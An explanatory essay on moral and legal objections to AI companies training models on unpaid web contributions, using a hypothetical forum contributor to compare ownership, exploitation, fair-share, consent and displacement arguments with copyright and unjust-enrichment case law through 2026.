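# Labour-based objections to training AI on web content

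## What the labour-based objection says

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on text that other people wrote. Many of those people worked without pay, answering questions on forums, editing encyclopedias or moderating discussion boards. The labour-based objection is a family of moral arguments about how AI companies use this work. The arguments share the idea that unpaid contributors can have a complaint against a company that profits from their effort, even if the company has broken no copyright law.

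In a hypothetical case, Ana has written 400 answers on a programming forum without pay. She posted them under a share-alike copyright licence, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author and release their adaptations on the same terms. Without asking her, a company trains a model on her answers and a great deal of other text, and sells coding help by subscription.

### From a forum post to a paid product

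Ana's answers can reach the company by several routes. The most common is scraping, which uses an automated program to copy web pages in bulk. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of public and practitioner opinion, developers gather much of their training data by scraping most of the web content available to them. Some run their own scrapers, and others use Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Microsoft advertised its MAI models as trained only on clean and commercially licensed data, but The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* later reported that the company had used both its own scrapers and Common Crawl.

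Scraping may not be necessary. Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, is available as a single public download, and *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used that download to study the site. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a Texas Law Review article, describes platforms that license their users' posts to AI firms or train their own models on them. If the forum's owner licenses its posts, the AI company pays the owner and not Ana.

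People and programs then filter out spam, duplicates and abuse. Peter Mawhorter, writing on Wellesley College's computer science site, lists the human filtering as an ingredient of a usable model, separate from the raw text.

Then the company trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the text well. Software splits Ana's answer into words and fragments of words. The model takes the opening of the answer and computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the fragment Ana wrote and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this step across an enormous body of text. The finished model consists of these numbers and usually contains no stored copy of Ana's answer, but there are exceptions. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024), a philosophical paper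 on image generators, cites experiments in which such systems returned near-duplicates of pictures from their training data, though Goetze judges these cases uncommon.

The company trains the model further, often with the help of paid workers who rate its responses, and then sells subscriptions to it. A customer with a problem that Ana once solved now gets working code. The response usually doesn't mention Ana or the forum, and the customer has little reason to go there.

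The company could do wrong at four points in this chain. It copies Ana's text without asking. It trains on the text, a use she may never have imagined. It sells the result and keeps the money. Its product may then draw readers away from the forum. The right remedy depends on which of these an objector has in mind. A right to have her answers left out of training would address a complaint about copying, but it would do little for a forum that has already lost its readers.

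### Five arguments

According to the ownership claim, the company stole from Ana. She made her answers by her own labour, people own what they make by their own labour so long as they had a right to the materials, and taking what someone owns without permission is theft. The second premise comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who reasoned that people own themselves, therefore own their labour, and therefore own the things they mix it with. Goetze applies this to artists and compares the AI developer to a baker who makes a cake with stolen grain, since the baker's work, though real, gives the baker no right to the grain. Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, extends the argument to everyone whose work went into the training data, including writers of Wikipedia articles, and concludes that they own a part of what the model produces, which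 is a much stronger claim than that the company should not have taken their work.

The exploitation claim does not depend on property rights. The company gains from Ana's work, and it gets that work on such good terms because she is in no position to bargain. Gaining from someone's weak position in this way is unfair, so the company exploits Ana even if she is no poorer than before. She has little leverage because deleting all 400 of her answers would hardly change the model, and copies would survive in old downloads anyway. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that people who contribute to open datasets have little power to keep technology companies from benefiting.

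The fair-share claim is that the company owes something to the forum's contributors as a group, though perhaps not a cheque to each of them. Ana and thousands of others built a shared resource, the company profits from it, and those who profit from a shared resource owe something to the people who built it. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues along these lines about scientific literature, and compares AI companies to the landowners who fenced off England's common fields. Williams also explains that licences like Ana's are meant to stop a "defector" from taking shared work private. The best-known one in software does this by requiring anyone who adapts a program to release the result on the same terms. On this view, a company that trains on share-alike text and sells access to a closed model looks like such a defector. Williams concedes that the comparison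 with land is imperfect, since training leaves the original text where it was. Any debt the company has would therefore be for profiting from the text rather than for depriving others of it.

The consent claim is that using a gift beyond its terms wrongs the giver. Ana agreed to help other programmers, and training a commercial model goes beyond what she agreed to, so the company wronged her. The obvious reply is that she put her answers on the public internet. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave a version of this reply when he described open web content as "freeware" that anyone may copy, under a social contract dating from the 1990s, as TechSpot reported. Kreuder answers that people who uploaded their work before generative AI was widely known could not have agreed to this use of it, even tacitly. This argument works well for Ana's older answers but less well for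 anything she posts today, knowing what happens to it.

The last claim is about displacement. The company built its model partly from the forum's answers, and programmers who would have gone to the forum ask the model instead. A forum that loses its readers and new questions declines, and its members lose something they valued. It is wrong to do this to a community with a product made from the community's own work. So the company wrongs the forum, and Ana as one of its members. The argument depends most on the final premise, because ordinary competitors draw customers away all the time and usually wrong nobody.

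Some people inside the industry take the mechanism seriously. Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, reported on a court brief, unsealed in September 2026, that quotes an internal Microsoft document. According to the document, the company's AI content strategy has started a "doom loop" that will damage both its models and the web, because the product threatens the suppliers it depends on. The brief also cites Microsoft data in which its Copilot assistant cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94%. News sites have advertising and subscriptions to lose, and a volunteer forum might fare better or worse.

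### How the arguments come apart

Protesters often make several of these complaints together. Small changes to Ana's case show that any one of them could be true even if the other four were false.

Suppose a hobbyist copies Ana's private drafts from a server she forgot to secure and uses them to train a model that nobody sells. If Locke is right, this is theft. But Ana hadn't offered the drafts to anyone, so the hobbyist didn't break the terms of a gift. The drafts were never part of a shared resource, nobody made money from Ana's weak position, and the forum is as busy as before.

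Or suppose Locke is wrong, and nobody can own an answer to a coding question. Ana answers questions on a forum on the understanding that only human readers will use her work. A charity accepts that condition to get access, then trains a free model on her answers. The charity has taken no property, made no profit and done the forum no harm, but it has broken the terms on which she gave her time.

To isolate exploitation, suppose one company runs the only site where specialists in Ana's field can meet. Its terms state plainly that it will own whatever she writes, keep it in a closed archive and train AI on it. She accepts because refusing would cut her off from her colleagues. She knowingly gave up her property, the archive was never a commons, and the site stays active. But the bargain may still be one that only a person without alternatives would accept.

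A company that grows rich on the forum's archive may owe a fair share of the forum's upkeep, much as a haulage firm owes something for the roads. That debt can remain even if Ana waives all her rights, announces that companies are welcome to train on her answers, and could just as easily have kept them to herself. In that case, she can't complain of theft, broken terms or a forced bargain, but the company may still owe its share.

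Even if the company bargains with a strong association of contributors and pays each of them a price they think fair, the forum can still empty out once the model goes on sale. Beginners who never wrote an answer may lose the most, since they had no share in the payment and now have nowhere to learn.

### The difference from a copyright claim

A copyright claim is about whether someone unlawfully copied protected expression, which in Ana's case means the words and code she wrote. Copyright does not protect the technique she explained or the evenings she spent working it out. US law also permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, and courts are still deciding how far that covers AI training. None of the five arguments depends on the outcome. A moderator who spends years deleting spam may write almost nothing that copyright could protect, but has still put labour into the resource that the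 company uses. Conversely, a publisher can win a copyright case over articles whose writers receive none of the money. Williams says outright that the issue is not how AI relates to copyright: "That which is legal may still be unjust." Goetze likewise makes an ethical case for artists' rights, as a step towards changing policy, and makes no claim about what current law provides. *ARTificial*, a Yale Law Journal essay, also separates the ethical question from the legal one, but without sharing Williams's and Goetze's conclusions. It rejects copyright as the right tool for dealing with generative AI and criticises public debate for conflating the unethical with the illegal. Ana's licence has both a legal and a moral side. The duty to credit her is a legal condition, while the hope that people who take from the forum will also give something back is mostly a moral one.

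### Where the objection came from

The argument predates chatbots. Tiziana Terranova's *Free Labor* (2003, first published in 2000) examined the unpaid work that kept the early commercial internet going, such as building websites, modifying software and writing to mailing lists. One of the essay's main examples is America Online (AOL), then a very large internet provider, which relied on volunteers to host its chat rooms. In 1996 more than 30,000 of these "community leaders" were helping AOL bring in at least $7 million a month. In early 1999 seven volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them back wages, though most of the others kept volunteering.

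Terranova accepted that the enthusiasm was real, describing the work as "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". The essay also allows that free labour is not necessarily exploited labour, since members of the early online communities gave their time willingly for the pleasure of talking to one another. Terranova explicitly rejects the idea of a pure gift economy that business later raided, and holds that the volunteers' desire to create and the companies' search for profit grew up together. The essay is therefore an awkward precedent for the ownership claim, because on that account there was no distinct moment of theft. It fits the exploitation claim better, because it describes a long dependence on people's real but unpaid work.

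Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that anyone whose information proves valuable to a computer system should be paid for it through a universal system of micropayments. He reasoned that software will still need data from people as it takes over more kinds of work. If that data counts as free, wealth will flow to whoever runs the biggest computers while everyone else gets poorer. Machine translation was a favourite example. In a talk reported by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Lanier described translation programs as statistical recombinations of real people's translations, and said the companies steal from millions of people a day to make the service work. In *The Future of Work*, a condensed interview, he suggested setting the price by asking how much worse the translation would be without a given person's data. For Ana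 the answer might be close to nothing, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay contributors individually.

Lanier and several co-authors, including the economist Glen Weyl, developed the idea into a short 2018 paper on treating data as labour. Li and colleagues later gave "data labor" a working definition: activities that produce digital records useful for generating capital. Brent Hecht, one of that paper's four authors, is also Microsoft's director of applied science, and the unsealed brief quotes him calling AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Constantin points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not the chief executive or a board member. The phrase is better read as the view of a researcher who had been writing about unpaid data work for years than as a confession by the company.

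### Whose labour

The definition from Li and colleagues is very wide. It covers Ana's answers, a search engine user's clicks, and the output of a worker paid to label images, and these people have different complaints.

Paid data workers label, sort and clean material for AI companies or their contractors. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026), a paper on AI in qualitative research, summarises earlier studies that found low wages, wage theft and exposure to disturbing content among these workers. These grievances are about a job, with a wage that could be higher and somebody who ought to pay it. Ana, however, has no contract with the AI company, and nobody promised her money.

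Professional authors, illustrators and journalists are closer to her, since companies scrape their work too and have usually never employed them. But they live by selling what they make, so a model that imitates it threatens their income, and they or their publishers often hold copyrights worth suing over. The news companies behind the unsealed brief are in this group, so Hecht's phrase about stolen labour became public through a copyright suit between businesses. Li and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, which they call livelihood overlap. Writing Wikipedia articles is near the low end of the scale, while producing commercial artwork or the code used to train a programming assistant is near the high end.

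One person can object both as a contributor and as a professional. If Ana programs for a living, she may also lose paid work to a coding assistant trained partly on her answers. She would have that professional complaint even if she had never posted on the forum.

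## What courts have decided on copyright and other claims

By December 2026 US judges had ruled on only a few lawsuits over AI training, and most of the plaintiffs were professional writers or publishers with copyrights to enforce. Ana has a copyright too, but it covers only part of what she contributed, and she would struggle to enforce even that. Federal copyright law also displaces many of the legal claims that come closest to a complaint about unpaid work.

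### What copyright protects

US copyright protects only original expression, meaning that its author used at least a little creativity. It leaves facts and techniques free for anyone to use, however hard someone worked to find them. Suppose Ana spends a weekend discovering why a popular database tool loses data, then posts a clear explanation and a ten-line fix. Copyright covers her sentences and, less securely, her code, but anyone may use what she discovered.

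The leading case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. Feist, which sold directories covering a wider area, asked to license the listings and copied them anyway when Rural refused. Some lower courts had protected compilations like Rural's under the "sweat of the brow" theory, which held that the work of gathering facts earned a right over them. The Supreme Court rejected the theory. Names and numbers are facts and an alphabetical list takes no creativity, so Rural had no copyright in its listings, however much work it took to collect them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged that it may seem unfair for others to use the results of a compiler's labour without paying, but wrote that the "primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors".

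This ruling excludes the simplest legal version of the objection, that Ana has a copyright in her answers because she worked on them. It doesn't settle the moral question, because the justices were interpreting the Constitution and a statute and didn't need to consider whether Feist owed Rural anything in fairness.

### The argument that copyright is only an incentive

O'Connor was relying on the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress create copyrights to promote progress. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same clause. A novel takes years to write but costs almost nothing to copy, and one person reading it doesn't prevent others from reading it too. If anyone could copy it immediately, novelists could not recover their costs and fewer people would write novels. So the state gives authors a temporary monopoly,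 and readers accept higher prices in return for more books. On this account, the monopoly should extend only as far as it leads to new work.

Goldstein and Salib argue that as long as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, writes bad poetry, people will keep paying for human poems, so poets need no protection from training. Once it writes good poetry cheaply, they argue, the public will have poems anyway, and the state will lose its reason to protect poets. They allow for an exception if AI could outdo humans in every existing style but never invent a new one. Innovators might then need a right against training to make their effort worthwhile. Even then, they expect AI companies to solve the problem by hiring the innovators.

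The dilemma applies better to poets than to Ana, because copyright never motivated her to write. She answers questions because people read her answers, thank her and help her in turn. If a chatbot takes away her readers, she may stop, and stronger copyright wouldn't bring her back. AI companies could hire experts to fill the gap, but the companies would own the results and the public would lose a free archive. So even someone who cares only about incentives has a reason to worry about forums, though not a reason to extend copyright.

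Goldstein and Salib also argue that copyright is a bad way to support people whose work AI replaces. It helps artists but not customer service workers who lose their jobs to chatbots. It puts the cost on AI developers in particular, which slows development, and it restricts access to ideas that everyone could otherwise use freely. They would prefer a universal basic income funded by general taxation.

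Their reply to the fairness complaint applies more directly to volunteers. They accept that models could never have become so good without content creators, but deny that contributing to another person's fortune gives someone a legal claim to part of it. They note that Anthropic's janitors and the accountants at its chip supplier get ordinary wages, and the parents of Anthropic's engineers get nothing. Under copyright law, David Bowie and Nirvana could borrow from the Velvet Underground's style without owing the band a royalty.

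The janitors and accountants are a weak comparison because they agreed a wage and received it. The parents are closer to Ana because they are also unpaid, but an employer has to reach an agreement with their grown-up child, whereas the AI company reached none with Ana. The examples do show that helping to make someone rich does not by itself create a legal debt. This makes the fair-share claim harder to defend, because its supporters have to explain why building a shared resource is different from raising an engineer. The examples do less to weaken the exploitation and consent claims, which rely on more than a contribution.

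### What Ana could sue over

Ana owns the copyright in her answers as soon as she writes them. Large platforms usually leave ownership with their contributors and take a broad, non-exclusive licence to use the posts and pass them on. If the forum's owner sells the posts to an AI company under such a licence, Ana has probably already given permission, whether or not she read the terms. If the company scraped the site without asking the owner, it can't rely on that permission, and Ana might have a claim.

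Ana would find a copyright claim hard to pursue. An American author must register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and hardly anyone registers forum answers. Authors who registered before the copying began, or within three months of publication, can ask for statutory damages without showing that they lost money. These damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If Ana registered late, she would have to prove an actual loss or identify the part of the company's profit that came from her answers. She gave the answers away, and they are a tiny part of the training set, so either sum would probably be too small to pay for a lawyer.

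Even a successful claim would not cover much of what makes an answer useful. If a customer asks why the database is losing data, and the model explains the cause in new words and writes its own version of the fix, the customer gets Ana's discovery without any of her expression.

### Whether share-alike terms reach a trained model

Ana posted under a share-alike licence, which may give her some control. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both use a Creative Commons licence of this kind. If a model counts as an adaptation of her answers, the licence's same-terms condition arguably requires the company to give the model away.

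That conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. The licence states that its conditions do not apply where an exception to copyright already allows the use, so if training is fair use in the United States, the company can ignore the share-alike condition.

If training needs permission, Ana would still have to show that the model is an adaptation. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed on the related question of whether a model contains copies of its training material. A High Court judge in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Under the Munich ruling, Ana's best case would concern answers that a model can reproduce nearly word for word, which probably excludes most of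 her 400.

The share-alike condition also applies only to adaptations that someone shares. A firm that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to the output has arguably not shared the model. Oddly, this makes a developer that publishes its model for free download more exposed to the condition than one that keeps everything secret, although the first developer has given much more back. Even if Ana won on every point, the usual consequence would be that the company had lost its licence and infringed her copyright. She could ask for damages or an injunction, but a court would be unlikely to order the company to publish the model.

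In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, programmers who had published open-source code sued over GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. In 2023 Judge Jon Tigar let them proceed with a claim that the defendants had broken the terms of open-source licences. This was an early ruling on whether the programmers had pleaded enough, and it did not decide whether a model is an adaptation of the code it was trained on.

### The two fair-use rulings of June 2025

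All the rulings so far depend on fair use. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market or value. Two judges on the same federal court in California applied these factors to chatbots within days of each other.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors had sued Anthropic over nine books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and later spent many millions of dollars buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. It kept all the copies in a permanent library and selected some for training.

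Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that training was fair use, as was scanning the purchased books, since each scan merely replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. Building a permanent library out of pirated books was not fair use. On training, he gave heavy weight to the first fair use factor and called the use "quintessentially transformative", meaning that Anthropic had copied the books for a new purpose. His reasoning centred on a comparison between a model and "any reader aspiring to be a writer" (IPWatchdog, 2025). It also mattered that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

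Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books, by spending more on other things, including staff writers to produce examples of good prose. The books therefore saved Anthropic wages, which is close to what the labour-based objection alleges. Alsup still held that the training was fair use.

In the second case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. According to Midpage's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta first tried to license books, then gave up and took them from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the use highly transformative and ruled for the company, but for narrower reasons. The plaintiffs had argued mainly that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost the chance to sell licences for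 training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", as Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reported. A separate claim over Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks to download the books was still pending.

Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked a much better argument, which became known as market dilution. A model trained on their books might flood the market with competing ones, and readers might buy fewer of the originals even if none of the new books copied a sentence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, describes Chhabria as ruling for Meta reluctantly and suggesting that training on copyrighted works will be illegal in most cases because of dilution. His suggestion is not binding, even on him, because the authors had produced no useful evidence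 of dilution and he did not need to decide the point.

The two judges disagreed about whether this kind of competition counts as harm. Alsup compared the authors' worry to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will produce more rival authors. Chhabria rejected the analogy, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted. Chhabria has the stronger argument here, because one teacher can't quickly produce millions of books, but not every loss of sales to a new technology is necessarily a legal injury. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria accepted that Llama would help people create new work, but rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest.

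Market dilution resembles the displacement claim in that a product made from people's work takes away their audience without repeating their words. But the relevant harm in copyright law is to the market for a work or to the work's value, and Ana's answers have always been free. She stands to lose a busy forum. Only a generous reading of "value" would bring that loss within the fourth factor, and neither judge had a reason to consider it because both cases were about books. As Goldstein and Salib point out, Alsup did not say whether training on publicly available websites is an infringement.

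### Who shared in the Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) called it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. The settlement amounts to about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

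The settlement covered people and companies that owned the right to reproduce a book Anthropic had downloaded from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror. The book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a timely copyright registration. This leaves out forum contributors, because their answers aren't books, have no ISBN and almost never have a registered copyright. Companies could also get those answers from public web pages without using a pirate library.

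The registration rule explains much of the authors' bargaining power. At the statutory minimum of $750 a book, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million. At the maximum for wilful infringement, it would have owed more than $70 billion. A jury was unlikely to award the maximum, but the possibility gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. Unregistered contributors can't threaten a company with statutory damages, even if it copied far more of their text than of any author's.

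Anthropic paid to settle a claim about how it got the books, not about training on them, which Alsup had already held was lawful. A developer that bought every book, or that trained only on pages anyone can open in a browser, would not have faced the same claim. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that AI companies owe people for training on their work, although news coverage has sometimes treated it as showing that they do. Some authors opted out of the settlement to sue on their own. Anthropic has replied that a three-year time limit bars their amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

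### The first appeal, and other rulings in 2026

Thomson Reuters, a publisher, did better in the first US appeal to address whether AI training can be fair use. Editors at Westlaw, its legal database, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine for legal questions to compete with Westlaw. A ROSS contractor used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with relevant and irrelevant passages from judgments.

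Writing for a three-judge Third Circuit panel, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The panel held that the Westlaw headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched to it.

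The ruling has mixed implications for Ana. Westlaw instructs its editors to generally follow the court's language and to stay within 800 characters where possible. If work written under those constraints can be creative enough for copyright, a typical forum answer easily is, but a short piece of code may not be. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the words would also restrict use of the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the panel got this doctrine wrong. If other courts agree with the critics, many three-line fixes will have no copyright protection.

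The ruling's implications for chatbots are less clear. ROSS's program only retrieved passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI suits almost at once. A chatbot that answers programming questions competes with a programming forum much as ROSS competed with Westlaw. But Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes and sold access to them, whereas no single person owns the forum's answers and nobody pays to read them.

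Trial courts have not settled on a consistent approach. At a hearing in late October 2026 on music publishers' claims over song lyrics, a California judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In November, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

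### Unjust enrichment

If copyright, which concerns copying, is a poor fit for unpaid work, a lawyer might turn to the law of unjust enrichment. It lets people recover a benefit that someone else holds unfairly at their expense. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's 2025 article in the *Ohio State Law Journal*, *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, makes the fullest case for applying it to AI training.

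On one view, copyright law leads to a dead end whichever way judges rule. A ruling that training infringes could end generative AI through damages and injunctions. If training is fair use, creators get nothing and may produce less, and models may deteriorate as they train increasingly on the output of other models. The threat to generative AI now looks overstated, since Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion and carried on. But that payment was for piracy, and a ruling that training itself infringes could cost companies far more.

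Gains can be sorted into three types. Wrongful enrichment comes from breaking a legal duty, as when someone fells a neighbour's trees and sells the timber. A court can take away the proceeds, but this category doesn't help creators if training is lawful. Rightful enrichment is a gain that the recipient has a good reason to keep, such as a gift or goods a customer has paid for. Unjust enrichment in the narrow sense is a gain that involves no wrongdoing but that the recipient has no good reason to keep. The standard example is a bank transfer to the wrong account, where the recipient is innocent but has to give the money back.

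Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan put AI training in this last category. They argue that AI companies benefit from the labour of human creators, who did not willingly give their work as a gift. In their view, it would be unjust for the companies to use this work without paying "fair wages", defined as roughly the market value of the services the companies received. A court would estimate the price that the two sides would have agreed if they had bargained.

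The remedy is deliberately weaker than a copyright owner's. Legal scholars distinguish a property rule, under which nobody may use a thing without the owner's consent, from a liability rule, under which others may use it if they pay. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want a liability rule, so Ana could collect some money but could not stop the company from training on her answers. They argue that this would protect creators without paralysing the industry, and that courts could also enforce it against foreign developers, whereas limits under US copyright law would mostly hold back American ones. They discuss both laypeople and professionals as possible claimants, so the theory is not limited to people who sell what they write.

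The argument is harder to make for a volunteer like Ana than for a novelist, because it depends on creators not having given their work away. Ana gave hers away under a licence that allows commercial use, so the company can say its gain is rightful. Her best answer is that she gave the work to other programmers, on conditions the company has ignored. If this consent claim fails, it is hard to see why the company's gain would be unjust in the legal sense.

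### Two obstacles to an unjust-enrichment claim

Courts have long refused to make people pay for incidental benefits, which are benefits they receive as a side effect of someone else pursuing their own purposes. In a 1909 Scottish case, Lord Dunedin gave the example of a man who heats his house and so warms his neighbour's. The neighbour does not owe him part of the coal bill. Without this kind of rule, shopkeepers could bill every business that gained from the customers they brought to the street, and people would constantly owe money for things they never asked for.

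Ana wrote her answers to help people on the forum, and the AI company also gained from them, as the neighbour gained from the man's warm house. But the neighbour only lived next door, while the company sent a program to collect her text, filtered it and built a product out of it. That makes the benefit look more like something the company took than something it happened to receive. Even so, taking what is freely available isn't usually unjust. A baker who studies a rival's shop window, for example, owes nothing for the ideas. So Ana needs some entitlement that the company disregarded, and for a piece of writing the obvious source is copyright law.

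The second obstacle is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Unjust enrichment is a state-law claim, and under section 301 of the federal Copyright Act it fails if the work falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right it asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. To survive, the claim needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

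US courts often dismiss claims that amount to "you used my writing and didn't pay" because they have no obvious extra element. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) cites such rulings in *Kadrey* and in the programmers' case against GitHub, along with others going back decades before generative AI. It also describes how David Millette, who makes YouTube videos, tried to get round the problem by suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment alone. Leaving copyright out of the complaint doesn't obviously help, since the test depends on what the claim protects, not on its label.

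The know-how in Ana's answers may go unprotected under both bodies of law. Copyright does not protect ideas, but many US courts treat them as part of copyright's subject matter once someone has written them down. On that view, federal law gives Ana no right over her discovery and also stops a state from giving her one through unjust enrichment. Defenders of the rule would say this result is intended, because Congress left ideas free for everyone to use and states shouldn't restrict them.

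Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan believe they can avoid preemption by concentrating on the training stage of AI development. They argue that copyright scholars have focused on how companies assemble datasets and on what finished models produce, and have neglected the training in between. In their view, a claim about training would address something that copyright does not. After *Bartz*, it is difficult to accept that training is either neglected or outside copyright. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic made copies at every stage of training, including the numerical versions that its software processed repeatedly, and Alsup analysed training as a use in its own right under copyright law.

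Li and Lee explain that common-law countries outside the United States mostly lack this kind of preemption, and that English law allows a claim in unjust enrichment alongside one for copyright infringement. Those countries also generally recognise unjust enrichment as an independent claim, while American courts have been inconsistent on this point. Li and Lee think judges may be reluctant to call AI training wrongful, and they favour unjust enrichment because a court could order a company to hand over a benefit without doing so.

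An English court would still have to develop the law considerably for Ana to win. English judges look for a specific reason why the gain is unjust, such as a mistake or pressure, and it is not enough that the company got rich and she didn't. The UK Supreme Court also held in 2017 that the claimant must normally have provided the benefit directly to the defendant. Ana gave her answers to the forum's readers, and the company collected them from the forum.

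### Reddit's case against Anthropic

Reddit, where unpaid users write the posts and unpaid moderators run the discussion boards, has so far avoided preemption. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that the company's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times and scraped it to train Claude. Reddit did not claim copyright infringement and would have struggled to, because its users own their posts and a company with only a non-exclusive licence can't sue over copying.

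*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the claims Reddit made instead: that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement, enriched itself unjustly, interfered with Reddit's servers (trespass to chattels), disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users, and competed unfairly. In July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint was really about unauthorised use of Reddit's content and that copyright law therefore displaced all five claims.

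Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to the state court in March 2026. Thompson accepted that posts and comments are the sort of material copyright covers, so Anthropic was probably right about the first part of the test. But Anthropic lost on the second part because Thompson thought each of Reddit's claims involved something more than copying, such as breaking restrictions on access, burdening the servers, interfering with Reddit's privacy promises to its users, or misleading Reddit about Anthropic's conduct.

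The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but Rijo explains that this statement rested on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer, and that any doubt at this stage counts in favour of the state court. By late September 2026, no court had ruled on whether Anthropic did what Reddit says, or whether Reddit should win if it did. Fair use may not help Anthropic against the contract claim, since it is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

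In 2024 Alsup, another judge of the same federal court, had dismissed a similar suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping firm Bright Data, partly on the ground that X was using its terms of service to set up a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. The concern applies to Reddit as well, because if a platform can use its terms to control text it doesn't own, it can charge for access that the writers might have been happy to allow. In July 2026, however, a judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content to sell to the AI search company Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

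Reddit's users are not parties to its case against Anthropic, though some of the allegations concern them, especially the one about privacy promises. A win for Reddit might make it harder for companies to train on posts that users have tried to remove, but damages would go to Reddit, which already sells access to its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. The dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic should also have paid Reddit for access. Users who object to any commercial training on unpaid work have the same complaint against Reddit's licensed customers, and the lawsuit does not address it.

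The table lists the legal claims first, then the five labour-based ones. The labour-based claims are moral claims, and the remedies listed for them are what an objector might ask for, not what a court would order today.

| Claim | Trigger | Claimant | Thing protected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying without permission, beyond fair use | The copyright owner, in practice one who registered early | Original expression | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
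| Unjust enrichment | Keeping a benefit without a good legal reason | The person at whose expense the company gained | The value of the benefit | Payment, but no veto |
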